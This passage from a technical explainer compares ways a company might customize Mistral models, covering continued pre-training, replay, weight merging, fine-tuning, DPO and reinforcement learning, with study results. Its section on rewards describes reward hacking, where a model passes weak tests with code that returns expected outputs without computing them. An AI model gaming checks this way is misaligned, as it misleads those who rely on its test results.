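| Company filings | 14 billion | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 billion | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 billion | 0.7% |
| General public text | 345 billion | 48.7% |

Even so, Bloomberg ran short of data. It had a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours. Under Hoffmann's rule, the best use of that budget was a model with about 50 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, but Bloomberg had only about 700 billion tokens. It could have added more public text, but it wanted finance to make up at least half of the mixture. It chose 50 billion weights and left part of the budget unused as a reserve for failures. The final run took 2.36 × 10²³ operations, more than the 6 × N × D estimate of 1.7 × 10²³, mostly because the team saved memory by computing some intermediate results twice.

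The model did well against the open models of its day. On five public finance tests, it averaged 62.5 points. The best of its three rivals, BLOOM, averaged 54.4, although it had more than three times as many weights. On Bloomberg's internal tests of whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, the model scored 62.5 and the nearest rival scored 35.8.

But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran it on the same five public tests and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores:

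| Test (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43.4 | 76.5 |
| Judging sentiment in financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Judging sentiment about a named subject | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 |

The first row matters most for Mistral's argument. In that test, the model receives an earnings report in its input and has to reason about the numbers. A general model did far better than a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of finance text.

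The comparison has limits. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. It had also gone through extensive post-training, while BloombergGPT was a base model. They also didn't run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tests, where specialist data might have helped more. Still, a buyer has to choose between existing models, and GPT-4, the general model, was stronger on four of the five tests.

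Narrowly specialized models did do better. A small language model fine-tuned only to classify headlines scored 95.4, well above both large models. On the test of finding names, an older kind of statistical model, trained on very similar agreements, scored 82.7.

Bloomberg's model also began to go out of date immediately because its financial data ended in July 2022. *FinGPT* (2023) put the model's training at 650,000 GPU-hours and pointed out that a model of fast-moving markets needs expensive retraining to stay current.

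### When starting from random weights makes sense

Domyn sells to the kind of regulated customer that Forge is aimed at, and it had thousands of chips. It still chose to start from an existing model, which had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens, and train it on another 2.5 trillion that Domyn selected. A company needs a specific reason to give up that earlier training and start from scratch.

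Data other than text can be a reason to train from scratch. Knowing English helps little in predicting the pressure inside a pump, so a sensor model gains less from starting with a language model's weights. Sensor data is also plentiful. A pump with 50 sensors, each read once a second, produces about 1.6 billion readings a year, and 100 such pumps produce 158 billion. Neighbouring readings are often nearly identical, so they carry much less information than the same number of words, but a forecasting model can also be much smaller than a chatbot and need less data. The company should still check first whether an existing base model, such as Mistral's Timestral, is suitable.

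The case for training from scratch is more mixed for rare languages and scripts. A tokenizer built mainly for English may break each character of an unfamiliar script into two or three tokens, which makes text slower to process and harder to learn from. A team that trains from scratch can design its own tokenizer. Salamanca told VentureBeat that the damaged manuscripts contained unique characters and that the digital copies were poor, although she did not say whether Mistral's model for them started from random weights. But rare languages also have the least text. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that one large web collection, after filtering, held only around 100 million tokens each for languages such as Basque and Punjabi. By the rule of thumb, that is enough text for a model with about 5 million weights. Such a project would need a lot of text in other languages, and might do better to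 extend an existing multilingual model.

A company may also need to know exactly what its model was trained on, for example to show a regulator or a court. The training data of an open-weight model may be secret, so the company may have to train from scratch to get a complete record. But the general text it trains on may include text it has no right to use. BloombergGPT's public data included 21 billion tokens from Books3, a collection of pirated books. To avoid such text, a company has to check the rights to trillions of tokens or accept a smaller model. If it uses synthetic text, it also has to find out what the model that generated the text was trained on.

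Finally, training from scratch is practical for very small models that do one job. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) presents a Spanish-language cybersecurity model with 42 million weights, trained on about 850 million tokens. Training it would take an H100 about nine minutes by the 6 × N × D estimate, at the speed assumed above. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up only 84 megabytes, so it could run on almost any device. But when the developers lengthened pre-training and fine-tuned the model again, its score for calling software tools fell to zero while its general language scores held steady. They traced the failure to the fine-tuning data, in which a few hundred conversational examples were repeated so often that they outweighed the examples of tool use.

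## What changes when the company starts from a Mistral open-weight model?

Continued pre-training uses the same procedure and loss formula as training from scratch, but it starts with weights from an earlier training run on general text instead of random weights. The model can already spell, translate and follow an argument when it processes the first company document. Its errors on that document come mostly from company-specific details, such as part names and fault codes, so further training mainly corrects those errors.

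Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured this head start in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from one mostly English collection, then on 300 billion from another. The second round of training lowered its loss on the second collection from 2.24 to 2.00. A model of the same design that started from random weights and trained only on the second collection reached 2.05. The head start also carried over between languages. A smaller model trained first on English and then on German reached a loss of 1.11 on German, compared with 1.17 for one trained only on German.

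### Mistral's models as starting points

Mistral's recent open-weight models differ greatly in how much memory and computing they need:

| | Small 4 | Medium 3.5 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 119 billion | 128 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Weights used for each token | 6 billion | 128 billion | 49 billion |
| Memory for the weights at 8 bits each | 119 GB | 128 GB | 1,050 GB |
| Memory to train all the weights | 1,900 GB | 2,000 GB | 17,000 GB |
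| GPU-hours for one pass over 6.7 billion tokens | 170 | 3,600 | 1,400 |

The training memory figures are based on an assumed 16 bytes per weight, a common figure that covers the weight itself, its latest adjustment and the running averages that the training software keeps. The GPU-hours are for the archive of 10 million documents, on H100 chips at the speed assumed in the previous section.

Medium 3.5 is a dense model, while Small 4 and Large 4 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In an MoE model, many layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Small 4 has 128 experts and uses four per token. Large 4 also uses four of 128, plus one that processes every token, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026).

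Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, explains in its guide to running Mistral's models that all 128 experts have to stay in memory because the router can pick only from those already loaded. Large 4 therefore needs about eight times as much memory as Medium 3.5, though less than half as much computing per token. In practice, an MoE model gains less than the table suggests, because the chips have to keep passing tokens to one another and seldom reach the assumed speed.

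MoE also complicates training on a narrow subject. Four of the 128 experts are active for each token, so each expert processes on average one token in 32, or about 210 million of the archive's 6.7 billion. If the router sends most repair reports to the same few experts, those experts change a lot and the rest hardly change, and the chips that hold the rest sit idle until the busy chips finish. Training software usually corrects for this by penalizing uneven use of the experts.

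Mistral (2026) lists the minimum hardware for running Small 4 as four "HGX H100", two "HGX H200" or one DGX B200 server. The first two figures probably count individual chips, since four H100s or two H200s have just enough memory for the weights at 16 bits. The example in Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 splits the model across eight chips, while the technology site i-SCOOP considers four realistic. Large 4 needs at least 14 H100s for its weights alone, even at 8 bits.

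The licences differ too. Small 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence with exceptions for companies with large revenue, which include many of Forge's intended customers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released Large 4's weights on 29 October. Three weeks earlier, Franzen (2026) had reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned to write its own licence for the weights. A Forge customer can presumably settle the terms in its contract, but a company that downloads the weights has to check the licence terms first.

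Continued pre-training usually starts from a base checkpoint, saved before any post-training. Mistral published one for Large 3, an older model with 675 billion weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index. But Mistral has already trained the released version of Small 4 to follow instructions and reason step by step, and has put the released version of Large 4 through weeks of extra reinforcement learning. More next-token training on plain documents can undo some of that post-training.

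### What the model loses

Catastrophic forgetting follows from the training objective. Most weights contribute to many abilities. When the model trains on repair reports, each step adjusts the weights to predict those reports better, and the loss does not rise if the model gets worse at French or arithmetic.

Timothée Lacroix argues that the owner of a small model can choose what to drop. On that view, some of this loss is a fair trade, since the pump maker would gladly accept a model that is worse at poetry if it is better at fault codes. BusinessGhana reported that Lacroix also said Mistral advises on which model and hardware to use but leaves both decisions to the customer.

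Plain continued pre-training doesn't let the company choose which abilities the model loses. It weakens whichever ones the new text doesn't exercise. These might include poetry, but also French, arithmetic or refusing to bypass a safety lockout. To choose what it gives up, the company has to protect the abilities it wants to keep and test for them afterwards.

### Learning rate and replay

By the end of pre-training, the learning rate has usually fallen to a small fraction of its peak. A model trained further at that rate forgets little but learns little. Ibrahim's team therefore "re-warmed" the rate, raising it to its earlier peak of 0.0003, and then lowered it again over the new run. Models trained this way learned the new text clearly better but forgot more of the old.

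Part of the forgetting came from the higher learning rate. When the team re-warmed a model and continued training it on its original data, the loss on that data still rose by 0.1 at its worst point. With new English text, it rose by 0.35. One way to avoid this is to start from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, as DeepSeek did when it trained its MoE model DeepSeek-V2 on another 6 trillion tokens. Developers seldom publish such checkpoints. Mistral could offer them to Forge customers, who would not get them with a download, but it has not said whether it does.

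The most widely used remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training text into the new text. Ibrahim's team started with a model of 405 million weights, already trained on 300 billion mostly English tokens, and trained it on 200 billion more. They varied how many of the additional tokens were German and how many were repeats of the English text. Before the additional training, the model's loss on English was 2.17.

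| Share of English in the new training | Loss on English | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on all 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 |

A rise in loss from 2.17 to 3.56 means the model gives the correct next English token, on average, only a quarter of the probability it gave before. With 25% replay, the probability drops by only 15%, and German performance is slightly worse. That run also matched the average loss of the new model in the last row, which needed two and a half times as much training.

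The change is milder for a company whose documents are in the same language as the base model's training text. When the 10-billion-weight model's training moved from one English collection to the other, its loss on the first collection rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay, but only to 1.79 with 5% replay. Its loss on the new collection was 2.00 either way.

Ibrahim's team could replay the original training data, but a company that downloads Mistral's weights doesn't have that data. It has to use public text that resembles the original, and the choice of text matters. DatologyAI, which worked with Thomson Reuters on Thomson Reuters' own models, compared its curated replay text with a public alternative. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), an account of the project, reports that the curated text raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points. Mistral has its own training data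 and mixing recipes, so its help with replay could be worth paying for.

A fixed share of replay also doesn't account for some abilities fading faster than others. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and Chen (2026) had the training program measure which kinds of text the model was forgetting and replay more of those. Across several models and subjects, this worked as well as or better than fixed shares they had tuned by hand.

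### Merging the old and new weights

Another remedy is to train hard on the new text and then move the weights part of the way back:

merged weight = m × weight after training + (1 − m) × weight before training

If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, and m is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.23. The company computes this for every weight in the model, which takes minutes and needs no further training.

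Thomson Reuters relied on merging because it started from a post-trained model, Qwen3.5-397B from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained this model on 200 billion tokens: a third its own and other curated specialist documents, a third synthetic text based on those documents, and a third general replay data.

The team first tried gentler training, with a lower learning rate, a shorter run or LoRA. Each reduced the forgetting but also reduced what the model learned by about as much. After post-training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pre-training, either on legal work or in general. The team then tested four learning rates, four run lengths from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and a range of values for m. Long runs at a high learning rate, merged with a low m, gave the best results. With the same amount of post-training, such a model beat the one without continued pre-training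 both on legal work and in general.

Thomson Reuters got nothing from gentle continued pre-training, even with its data and staff. The pump maker, or any other company, could easily pay for a small, cautious training run and end up no better off.

### Repeating the post-training

Post-training after continued pre-training has to restore lost behaviour and teach the model to use what it has learned, which can be a large job. According to NVIDIA, Domyn used about a million example answers and 100,000 preference pairs at this stage.

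At Thomson Reuters, continued pre-training used passages of at most 8,192 tokens, and the model got worse at handling long documents. Merging, preference training on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and reinforcement learning largely repaired this. On tests with long documents, the finished model did much better than the Qwen model it started from:

| Test scores | Qwen3.5-397B | Finished Thomson model |
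|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| General average | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |

These are good results, but they come from the whole process, so they don't show how much continued pre-training contributed. Long documents account for about three quarters of the gain in the general average. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, yet the scores they report for factual accuracy and robustness also fell. A drop in factual accuracy may matter more to a publisher of legal information than a drop in coding.

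### Why one pass over a document rarely teaches its facts

The model has to learn the new facts as well as avoid forgetting what it already knows. Suppose one manual contains the sentence "Code 93 means that flammable fluid is leaking from the rear seal", which is about 15 tokens long. Thomson Reuters' training run used 4.2 million tokens for each adjustment of the weights. In a run like that, the sentence would make up about one part in 280,000 of the text used for a single small adjustment.

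Repeating the sentence helps, but the model may then learn the wording and not the fact. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B, which is called the reversal curse. A technician who reports a leak at the rear seal and asks for the matching code might therefore get no useful answer. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The 600 repair reports on code 47 may well provide that many, but the three on code 93 are too few.

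Most successful projects avoid the problem by having a lot of text. Yang's team listed previous continued pre-training projects in medicine, law, mathematics and programming. The smallest had 14.9 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the company with 10 million documents has.

### Rewriting a small archive into a large one

Yang's team at Stanford tested whether synthetic text could make up for a shortage of documents. They used 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them, each with four possible answers.

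In their method, EntiGraph, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) first lists the important people, places, things and ideas in a document. Then it receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes a text about how they are related. For a pump manual, one text might connect code 93 with the rear seal, and another the rear seal, hot water and the maintenance schedule. A document with 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so even a short one can yield a lot of varied text. The team generated 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the original documents contained.

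They then trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on two passes over the synthetic text, with some general text as replay. They tested it with and without retrieval:

| Model | Documents available when answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the synthetic text | None | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Passages found by retrieval | 60.4% |
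| Llama 3 8B trained on the synthetic text | Passages found by retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | The right article | 86.1% |

Training on the original documents instead made the model worse than before, even with the number of passes and the share of replay tuned for best results. Simple paraphrases helped a little, but the benefit grew slowly as the team added more. With EntiGraph, accuracy kept rising by a similar amount each time the team doubled the synthetic text.

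The team also fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and had them summarize the articles from memory. When prompted for more detail, the model trained on the originals mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important points and only a few more errors.

It may seem odd that text without new information can teach a model so much. Yang's team explained it with a simple mathematical model, in which the documents state some relations directly and imply others. One report might link code 93 to the rear seal, and another might link the rear seal to hot water. A model that trains on the two reports learns both links, but not necessarily the link between code 93 and hot water. EntiGraph writes that link out. The share of relations that the model knows after t synthetic texts is then roughly

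K(t) = p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share that the documents state directly, and C is the further share that the synthetic texts can eventually add. The sum divides those added relations into groups. μₖ is the proportion in group k, and aₖ is the chance that one synthetic text covers a given relation in that group. The synthetic texts cover easy relations quickly and obscure ones slowly, so progress slows and eventually stops at p + C. Rewriting the documents can't teach the model a fact that they don't imply.

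The experiment is the best evidence here that training can put the contents of a small archive into a model's weights. It is a weaker argument for buying such training, because retrieval alone did better than training alone, and adding training to retrieval gained only 2.3 points. Giving the right article to a stronger general model gained far more. The test did favour retrieval, since every question named the article and its author, unlike the vaguer questions real technicians ask, and the search almost always found the article.

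The method also becomes expensive for large archives. At the same ratio, a capable model would have to write 2.3 trillion tokens of synthetic text from 6.7 billion tokens of documents. The pump maker would do better to apply the method to a few hundred important manuals. Thomson Reuters was similarly selective on a larger scale, discarding over 98% of its pool of possible training text and having a model rewrite selected documents in many formats.

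### When a better base model comes out

A custom model inherits the abilities its base had when training began, and it stays the same when Mistral releases a better base. This gives the company the control that Salamanca promised, since no update can break its software, but it also means the software doesn't benefit from Mistral's improvements.

A company moving from Small 4 to Large 4 cannot transfer the changes it made to Small 4's weights, because Large 4 has a different number and arrangement of weights. It cannot merge the two models for the same reason. It can reuse its cleaned documents, synthetic text, approved answers and tests, but it has to run the training again, find new settings for the learning rate, replay and merging, and repeat the post-training.

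Base models improve quickly. Mistral AI reported that Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41% in the three weeks between the model's preview and the release of its weights. Mistral also plans a new generation of specialized models based on Large 4.

Chen and colleagues similarly estimate that their training produced a gain of up to seven months. Their Qwen base was roughly level with the leading models of November 2025, and the finished model beat some released as late as June 2026 on many tasks. If general models keep improving at that rate, and a company makes the same gain and then stops training, new base models will catch up with its model within about seven months. The company's advantage on private facts should last longer, because new base models will not have been trained on them.

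Chen and colleagues suggest building each new version on the company's own previous one, so that it depends less and less on the original base model. This preserves everything the company has taught the model but misses the improvements in newer base models. Their first two models took three months from the first experiments, and they expect later rounds to go faster. A company without a team like theirs would have to pay for much of the work again each time it changed its base model, whereas a company that relies on retrieval can keep its document index and connect a new model to it.

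The new base may also have different licence terms and memory requirements. For example, moving from Small 4 to Large 4 would mean giving up the Apache licence and needing almost nine times as much memory.

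## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add?

Continued pre-training teaches a model which text is likely in a company's documents, but the model needs post-training to learn which answer a technician should get. Mistral often contrasts Forge with fine-tuning, yet it lists SFT, LoRA and DPO among Forge's tools, and all three are kinds of fine-tuning. VentureBeat also lists ODPO, a variant of DPO. Salamanca was criticizing a narrower product, an API that offered only SFT and very few settings.

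### Uploading examples to an API

Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* describes the usual way to fine-tune a model. The customer writes a file in which each line is one conversation, with a user's message and the desired reply. It uploads the file, picks a model from a list, and sets the learning rate and the number of training steps. Mistral's machines check the file and run the training. The customer then gets the name of its tuned model and sends the model questions through the same API as before.

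SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, but the training program computes it only on the reply. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the approved answer, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the approved answer is "Replace the rear seal", with one token per word, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 50%, 90%, 20% and 80%. The loss is 0.66. If training raises the probability of "rear" from 20% to 60%, the loss falls to 0.38. The question affects these probabilities, but this training doesn't teach the model to write questions.

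Such jobs can be tiny. By Mistral's rule of thumb, one training step covers about a megabyte of examples. If the pump maker's 2,000 examples average 1,000 characters each, they total about two megabytes, so three passes over them would take about six steps.

Mistral's *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* describes a task for which this was enough. The software company phospho ran a search chatbot that had to decide whether each query was about the news. It collected decisions that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had made on real queries and used 70% of them to tune Mistral 7B, a small model. Training took about 10 minutes.

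| Score on held-out queries | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all queries classified correctly) | 87% | 96% |
| Recall (share of news queries found) | 20% | 90% |
| F1 (combines recall with the share of "news" labels that were right) | 20% | 78% |

The model improved more than the rise in accuracy suggests. The three scores imply that only about 8% of the queries were about the news, so a program that always answered "not news" would have been 92% accurate, better than the untuned model. In 1,000 queries, the untuned model would find 16 of the roughly 80 about the news and wrongly flag 64 others, while the tuned model would find 72 and wrongly flag about 33. Tuning also shortened the input, excluding the query itself, by 34%, because the model no longer needed instructions for calling a function. However, the scores measure agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, so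 the tuned model may have learned some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes.

### LoRA: training a small set of added weights

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. A typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. The constant α scales the change. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

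LoRA trains fewer numbers by restricting how W can change. For example, if W has three rows and three columns, the rank r is 1, and α/r is 1, then B could be (1, 0, 2) and A could be (0.1, 0, −0.2). The top row of W then changes by (0.1, 0, −0.2), the middle row doesn't change, and the bottom row changes by (0.2, 0, −0.4). Six numbers determine all nine changes, but each row can change only by a multiple of the same pattern, A. A higher rank allows more patterns.

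LoRA mainly saves memory. Training all the weights of Mistral Small 4 takes about 1,900 gigabytes, as the previous section estimated. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 238 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the added weights, called an adapter, need comparatively little. LoRA reduces computing by less. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for developers, puts it at about 67% of the computing for full fine-tuning, because the program doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. One server can also hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, such as one for technicians and one for the sales team.

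The AI company Thinking Machines tested whether this restriction makes the model worse, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and ranks from 1 to 512. *LoRA Without Regret*, which the company published in September 2025, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples. This required adapters on all of the model's layers and a learning rate about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when each step used a very large batch of examples.

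With larger datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter on every layer has about 44 million weights. If the pump maker's 2,000 approved answers average 200 tokens, the adapter has about 110 weights for each token. The archive's 10 million documents contain 6.7 billion tokens, or about 150 tokens for each weight. Thomson Reuters likewise found that LoRA learned too little during continued pre-training to be useful. LoRA is therefore a reasonable default for teaching a model how to answer, but not for teaching it an entire archive.

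### What example answers teach well and badly

SFT is good at teaching form. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research that found models learn mainly the style of their fine-tuning examples, and few facts. SFT also suits narrow tasks with a fixed set of answers. In the finance tests described earlier, a small model fine-tuned only to classify headlines beat GPT-4 by nine points.

New facts are harder to teach through fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts that it didn't learn in pre-training. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization, and repeated each question with different prompts. They sorted the facts by how often the model got them right, then fine-tuned copies of the model on one group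 at a time. The test questions were about other facts, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

| How the base model had answered the questions used for tuning | Test score at the best stopping point | Test score after 50 passes | Score after 50 passes on test facts the base model knew well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
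| Correctly only with random sampling | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never correctly | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last row shows a risk for companies. After 50 passes, the model could recite all the new facts in its examples, but it gave wrong answers for nearly half of the test facts it had reliably gotten right before. Stopping early, usually after 5 to 10 passes, avoided most of this loss, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the new facts. A company that uses plain SFT to teach facts has to choose between teaching few of them and making the model less accurate on others.

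Fine-tuning worked best on facts that the model already sometimes got right. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows. They tested an older model on trivia with very short answers, so the damage may be larger or smaller for a current model and longer examples. Their conclusion probably still holds, because SFT usually presents a fact in one wording, and models need to see it in many, as shown in the previous section.

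*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later research into the causes. One study found that after learning new facts, models gave the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. A model trained on "code 93 means a leak at the rear seal" might start to blame the rear seal for other codes. Another study found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training examples gave to such questions. As a precaution, the pump maker could include examples that answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't have that code, check the manual", which would make the model more likely to say the same about a code it has never seen.

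### Learning from better and worse answers

SFT's loss also doesn't separate major errors from minor ones, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. A dangerous torque value and a harmless synonym both count only as deviations from the approved text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy from before this stage:

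m = β × [ln(p(better) / p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p₀(worse))]

L = −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to a whole answer, p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to the same answer, and β is a constant, for example 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better answer ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, m rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. For the pump maker, the better answer might include an instruction for the technician to release the pressure before opening the pump, and the worse one might leave that out.

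The abbreviation ODPO has two meanings. In Amini's paper it stands for DPO with an offset, which accounts for how much better one answer is than the other. The loss becomes −ln σ(m − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the gap between the answers' quality scores. Suppose engineers score answers out of 10, and Δ is a tenth of the gap. For a safe answer with 9 points and a dangerous one with 2, Δ is 0.7, and the loss at m = 0.46 is still 0.82. For two safe answers with 9 and 8 points, Δ is 0.1 and the loss at the same m is 0.53. Training therefore keeps adjusting the model more strongly for the pair with the dangerous answer. In tests on small models, Amini and colleagues found that the offset usually gave a better balance between raising scores and staying close to the original model, especially when pairs were scarce.

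Mistral's researchers use ODPO to mean *online* DPO, so this is probably what Forge offers. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's paper on a family of small models, explains the method. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed list of pairs, which may not include the mistakes the model makes as it changes. In the online version, the current model writes two answers to each question, and a second model estimates the probability that people would prefer one over the other. The loss weights both answers by these probabilities instead of using an offset, so a clear preference changes the model more than a near tie does.

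Online training also catches faults that no one thought to list. Some of Mistral's models would repeat themselves endlessly, so the training program automatically marked any such answer as the worse of the pair. Mistral found that online DPO matched people's preferences significantly better than SFT or ordinary DPO.

Distillation, another of Forge's methods, supplies more information per example than SFT. The model learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token:

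L = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, where q is the stronger model's probability and p is the learner's. After "Replace the rear", the stronger model might give "seal" 70%, "gasket" 25% and all other tokens a combined 5%. SFT on the word "seal" would treat "gasket" as no better than an unrelated word such as "banana". When Mistral trained its 3-billion-weight model to reason with ordinary SFT, the output was rambling and repetitive. Distillation from a larger reasoning model reduced the problem.

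### Reinforcement learning from people's ratings

The score that reinforcement learning gives to each of the model's own answers is called the reward. When people supply it, they usually compare pairs of answers. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a number r, such that

P(people prefer answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

If two repair instructions have rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Training then raises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

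average of [r − β × ln(p/p₀)]

If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 100 times as likely as before, the penalty reduces its reward from 2 to 1.54. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those that people rated. Without the penalty, training can produce odd answers that score well but aren't useful.

### Reinforcement learning from automatic checks

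For some tasks a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral trained its first reasoning models this way in mathematics and programming. Mistral used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

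An answer in the required format earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct one earned another 0.9. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, all in the right format, and two are correct, the average reward is 0.325. Each correct answer is then 0.675 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.225 below it. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A limit on each update keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. Mistral set the limit on increases in a token's probability at 26% to 28%, so a token with a probability of 10% could rise little above 12.8% in one update.

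If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens what a model can already do occasionally. A model that has never encountered code 93 will hardly ever guess its meaning, so reinforcement learning is even less suited than SFT to teaching private facts.

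It also makes the choice of problems important. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. It removed those that a program could not check reliably, then had a model attempt each remaining problem 16 times and dropped the ones that were too easy or never solved. It also dropped problems where most attempts agreed on a different answer from the official one, since the official answer was probably wrong.

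| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1% | 59.4% |
| Calling software functions | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Following instructions | 86.8 | 87.4 |

The gains carried over between subjects. A smaller model trained only on mathematics improved from 22.7% to 38.3% on the programming test. SFT and reinforcement learning worked better together than separately. The smaller model scored about 65% on AIME 2024 after either one alone, and 70.7% after SFT on the larger model's solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

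### Rewards that are hard to game

Reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the model can attempt tasks and a reward that is high only when the model succeeds, and an archive of documents provides neither. If there is an easier way to earn the reward than succeeding at the task, the model tends to learn it, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking.

Code fits these requirements well. In the Magistral project, a program extracted the model's code, ran it on 20 tests and gave the 0.9 only if it passed them all. Mistral also tried giving partial credit for each test passed. Training went faster because fewer groups ended in a tie, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. The researchers suggested that partial credit may reward wrong solutions. A model can also pass tests that are too few or too predictable by writing code that returns the expected outputs without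 doing the calculation.

Tool use is similar. The pump maker could build a copy of its parts-ordering system and ask the model to order the correct seal for a given pump. A program would then check whether the copy contains exactly one order, for the right part and the right site. A convincing explanation from the model wouldn't affect the result. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* names mathematics, code and tool use as the areas where automatic checks have often replaced learned reward models. When Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks this autumn, the gains Stanciuc reported were in coding and cyber defence, where such checks are often possible.

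Open-ended advice has no such check. If a technician asks whether to repair an old pump or replace it, the right answer depends on costs and risks that may not become clear for years. In *Ministral 3*, Mistral wrote a list of specific criteria for each question and had another language model judge which ones an answer met. The reward was the share of criteria met. This improved general chat and instruction following without harming mathematics and programming.

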